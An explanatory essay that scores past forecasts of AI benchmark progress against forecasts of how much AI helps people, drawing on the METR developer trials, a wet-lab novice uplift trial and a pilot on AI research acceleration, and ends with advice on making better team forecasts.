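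## How forecasts of AI progress and of team performance turned out

Many forecasts about AI can now be scored because their target dates have passed. Most are about AI systems working alone, and nearly all the people who made those expected too little progress. Forecasts of how well people would perform with AI are much rarer. In two well-documented cases from 2025, forecasters expected people to do better with AI than they did.

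### AI alone improved faster than most people predicted

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. On a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

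Most other people predicted even less. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who expected what these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

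The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd gives two main reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also tended to add percentage points when multiplying would have been better. In the invented law firm example, where the scores were 7, 15 and 30, someone who saw the rise from 7 to 15 and added another eight points would have predicted 23 for the third year instead of 30.

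Forecasters did better in a survey that Epoch AI scored with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so only some respondents had seen its higher scores.

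| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (1 is the expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

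Forecasts for Cybench were probably too low because cybersecurity skill rose unusually fast. Epoch AI suggests that they were too low partly because forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which could draw scrutiny. But Pimpale and colleagues, who extrapolated curves without guessing at companies' motives, missed in the same directions, with forecasts of 66% on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

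According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey also found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the one-year forecasts as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is little evidence of whose longer-run forecasts are right.

### Forecasters expected too much of novices with AI

While Active Site was testing whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the share of novices that the forecasters expected to finish all the core tasks. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

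| Forecasters | Median without AI | Median with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. There were only 17 of them, so their poor result could be partly luck. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew their sample at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws, so the ranking is likely but not certain.

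The trial is strong evidence that the predicted success rates for novices with AI were too high. If 27% of them could finish, we would expect about 21 of the 77 to do so, but only four did. Even if the true rate were the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes would be under 0.5%. The trial is much weaker evidence against the forecasts of how much AI multiplies a novice's chance of finishing. So few people finished in either group that the 95% interval for this ratio includes all three forecasts.

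### What people predicted for METR's developers

Becker and colleagues collected forecasts for METR's early-2025 trial from 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts. The experts received a detailed description of the study, the software projects and the developers' experience with AI. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers themselves predicted 24% before they started. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, although it had made them 19% slower.

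The developers were much better at judging which tasks AI would help with. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a time saving of at least a third, and the less they expected from it, the more it slowed them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in METR's second trial, where AI made developers about 6% faster overall but 12% faster on the tasks where they had predicted a large gain.

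### Why the errors went in opposite directions

In biology, similar groups of forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how well novices would do with it. This suggests that the difference isn't simply due to people who predict trials being more enthusiastic about AI than people who predict benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

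Benchmarks leave out the work of using AI, such as checking its output. In METR's screen recordings, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting AI output and 4% waiting for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so these two activities took up about 15% of the time a task would have taken without it. Even after subtracting them, tasks took about 4% longer than without AI, whereas the economists had expected them to take 39% less time. Writing prompts also took time, but most of the forecasting error must come from AI saving less work than the experts expected. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and said it lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

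Forecasters can also misjudge how people perform without AI. The virologists expected 30% of unaided novices to finish, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. This overestimate probably explains much of their error. It doesn't explain the superforecasters' error, because they were nearly right about the unaided group and still expected AI to double the success rate. In METR's trial, experts may have underestimated how quickly developers work on code they know well. AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best.

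There is only weak evidence for the popular explanation that participants lacked practice. In METR's study, the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. In METR's (2026) lessons from the biology trial, Righetti suspects that many participants were slow to learn how to use AI well, but says more data is needed to know whether habits such as uploading photographs would have helped.

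A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of forecast are about different things. Someone who forecasts a benchmark score predicts how much the best system will improve by a future date, and many companies are competing to raise that score. The forecasters in the two trials estimated how much existing models were helping ordinary participants on average. A person can overestimate how useful AI is today and also underestimate how fast it will improve. In a forecast about lawyers in 2031, those two mistakes would partly cancel out.

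Two trials are also too few to show that people usually expect too much of human-AI teams. Zhang and colleagues found large gains when novices used models from the same period for biology tasks on a computer. If the 77 forecasters had been asked to predict the results of that study, their forecasts might have been accurate or even too low.

Forecasters may already have expected too little from people working with AI in one case. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. But the estimate could be well off. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on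 how it analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica reports.

Forecasters also underestimated some things that don't measure what teams achieve. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Revenue also beat most forecasts. But people can use AI without benefiting from it, as the developers in METR's study did when they kept using AI that slowed them down because they believed it was helping. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", and OpenAI did. Epoch AI counts this as underestimating uplift, but the question depended on how OpenAI rated its own models, not on how well anyone performed with them.

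### Were the team forecasts wrong, or only early?

The economists' forecast that AI would cut developers' time by 39% was wrong for early 2025, but it could be about right for a later date. METR's second trial, which began about six months after the first, gives some idea of how much later. For developers who took part in both trials, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31%, to 0.82. Another drop of that size would bring the ratio to 0.57, slightly below the 0.61 that the economists predicted, and their forecast would then have been about a year early.

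That figure is too uncertain to rely on. The drop between the trials could have been as small as 5%, and at that rate it would take about three more years to reach 0.61. The second trial may also have missed much of the improvement, since METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. So the forecasts for developers look at least partly early, but the trials don't show whether they were early by months or years.

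After learning the result of the biology trial, forecasters seem to have decided that they had misjudged the size of the effect. Their median prediction for the success rate of novices with AI was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030, with the middle half of the 2030 forecasts between 8% and 15%. They changed their minds a lot after one trial, and their new forecasts imply that five years of better models would barely double the success rate. That may be right if novices mostly fail because they lack manual skill. But if they fail because they can't describe what went wrong, a model that can identify the problem from a photograph might help far more than these forecasts imply.

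A single repeat of the same size may not be enough to distinguish a true rate of 7% from one of 11%. Among 77 people, a 7% rate could easily produce anywhere from one to ten successes by chance, and an 11% rate would produce eight or nine on average.

### Forecasting what faster AI research would do

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI will greatly speed up AI research and what would happen if it did. The participants were eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

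METR asked experts and superforecasters to predict growth in "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computation and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

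METR then asked how various test results would change these answers. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. Nearly all of that change came from the superforecasters. Scores above the human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would hardly change anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected them by 2027. Participants disagreed more about what it would mean if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. The participating experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

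The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the effects on society. METR asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimate for each event was over 18%, while the superforecasters' was less than 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects anyway. The two groups were in effect disagreeing about bottlenecks outside the AI companies, which no test of an AI system could resolve.

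With 18 participants, some of whose answers varied by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have been different. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because it concerns one company and uses another measure.

### Making better forecasts about teams

A forecaster should predict the results with and without AI separately. If the virologists had predicted only the difference, their large error about unaided novices would have been hidden. Forecasters can often measure the unaided result instead of guessing it. For example, the law firm can have its lawyers review a few contracts without AI before anyone predicts how they will perform with it.

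Asking for a range also helps. METR asked its experts for a single estimate, so we can't tell whether they thought a slowdown was nearly impossible or fairly likely. The firm should ask how likely it is that lawyers with the model will do worse than lawyers without it.

No one kind of forecaster has been consistently best. Superforecasters did better than the specialists on the biology trial but worse than AI experts on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. The firm could reasonably ask its own lawyers, some AI specialists and a few experienced forecasters, and treat wide disagreement among their forecasts as a reason to run a trial.

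AI systems can now provide a cheap extra forecast. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best forecasting bots did about as well as ten professional forecasters. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, so it matters to choose bots with good records. These results don't show how well bots would predict the outcome of a trial of people using AI.

People who overestimate AI's total effect on their work can still predict which tasks AI will help with most, as the developers in METR's study did. The firm's lawyers may likewise be able to rank contracts by how much the model will help, and a trial can then measure the gain.

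Forecasters should also say in advance what result would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked people how they would revise their estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% under that hypothetical result, but fell to 0.2% after the actual trial. Such questions are most useful when the result is uncertain, which is why RE-Bench scores were of so little use in METR's pilot.

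Researchers most need many more forecasts of team results that they can later score. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest included uplift in their survey for 2026. METR wants to survey the same technical workers again, which would show whether the gain they predicted for March 2027 matches the one they then report. Researchers could also collect forecasts before new trials. METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese edition of its research notes, describes a pilot from November 2026 in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Asking a few dozen people to predict the difference before each trial like this would take little effort. If the law firm did the same before its six-monthly reviews, it would have about ten scored forecasts by the end of 2031.
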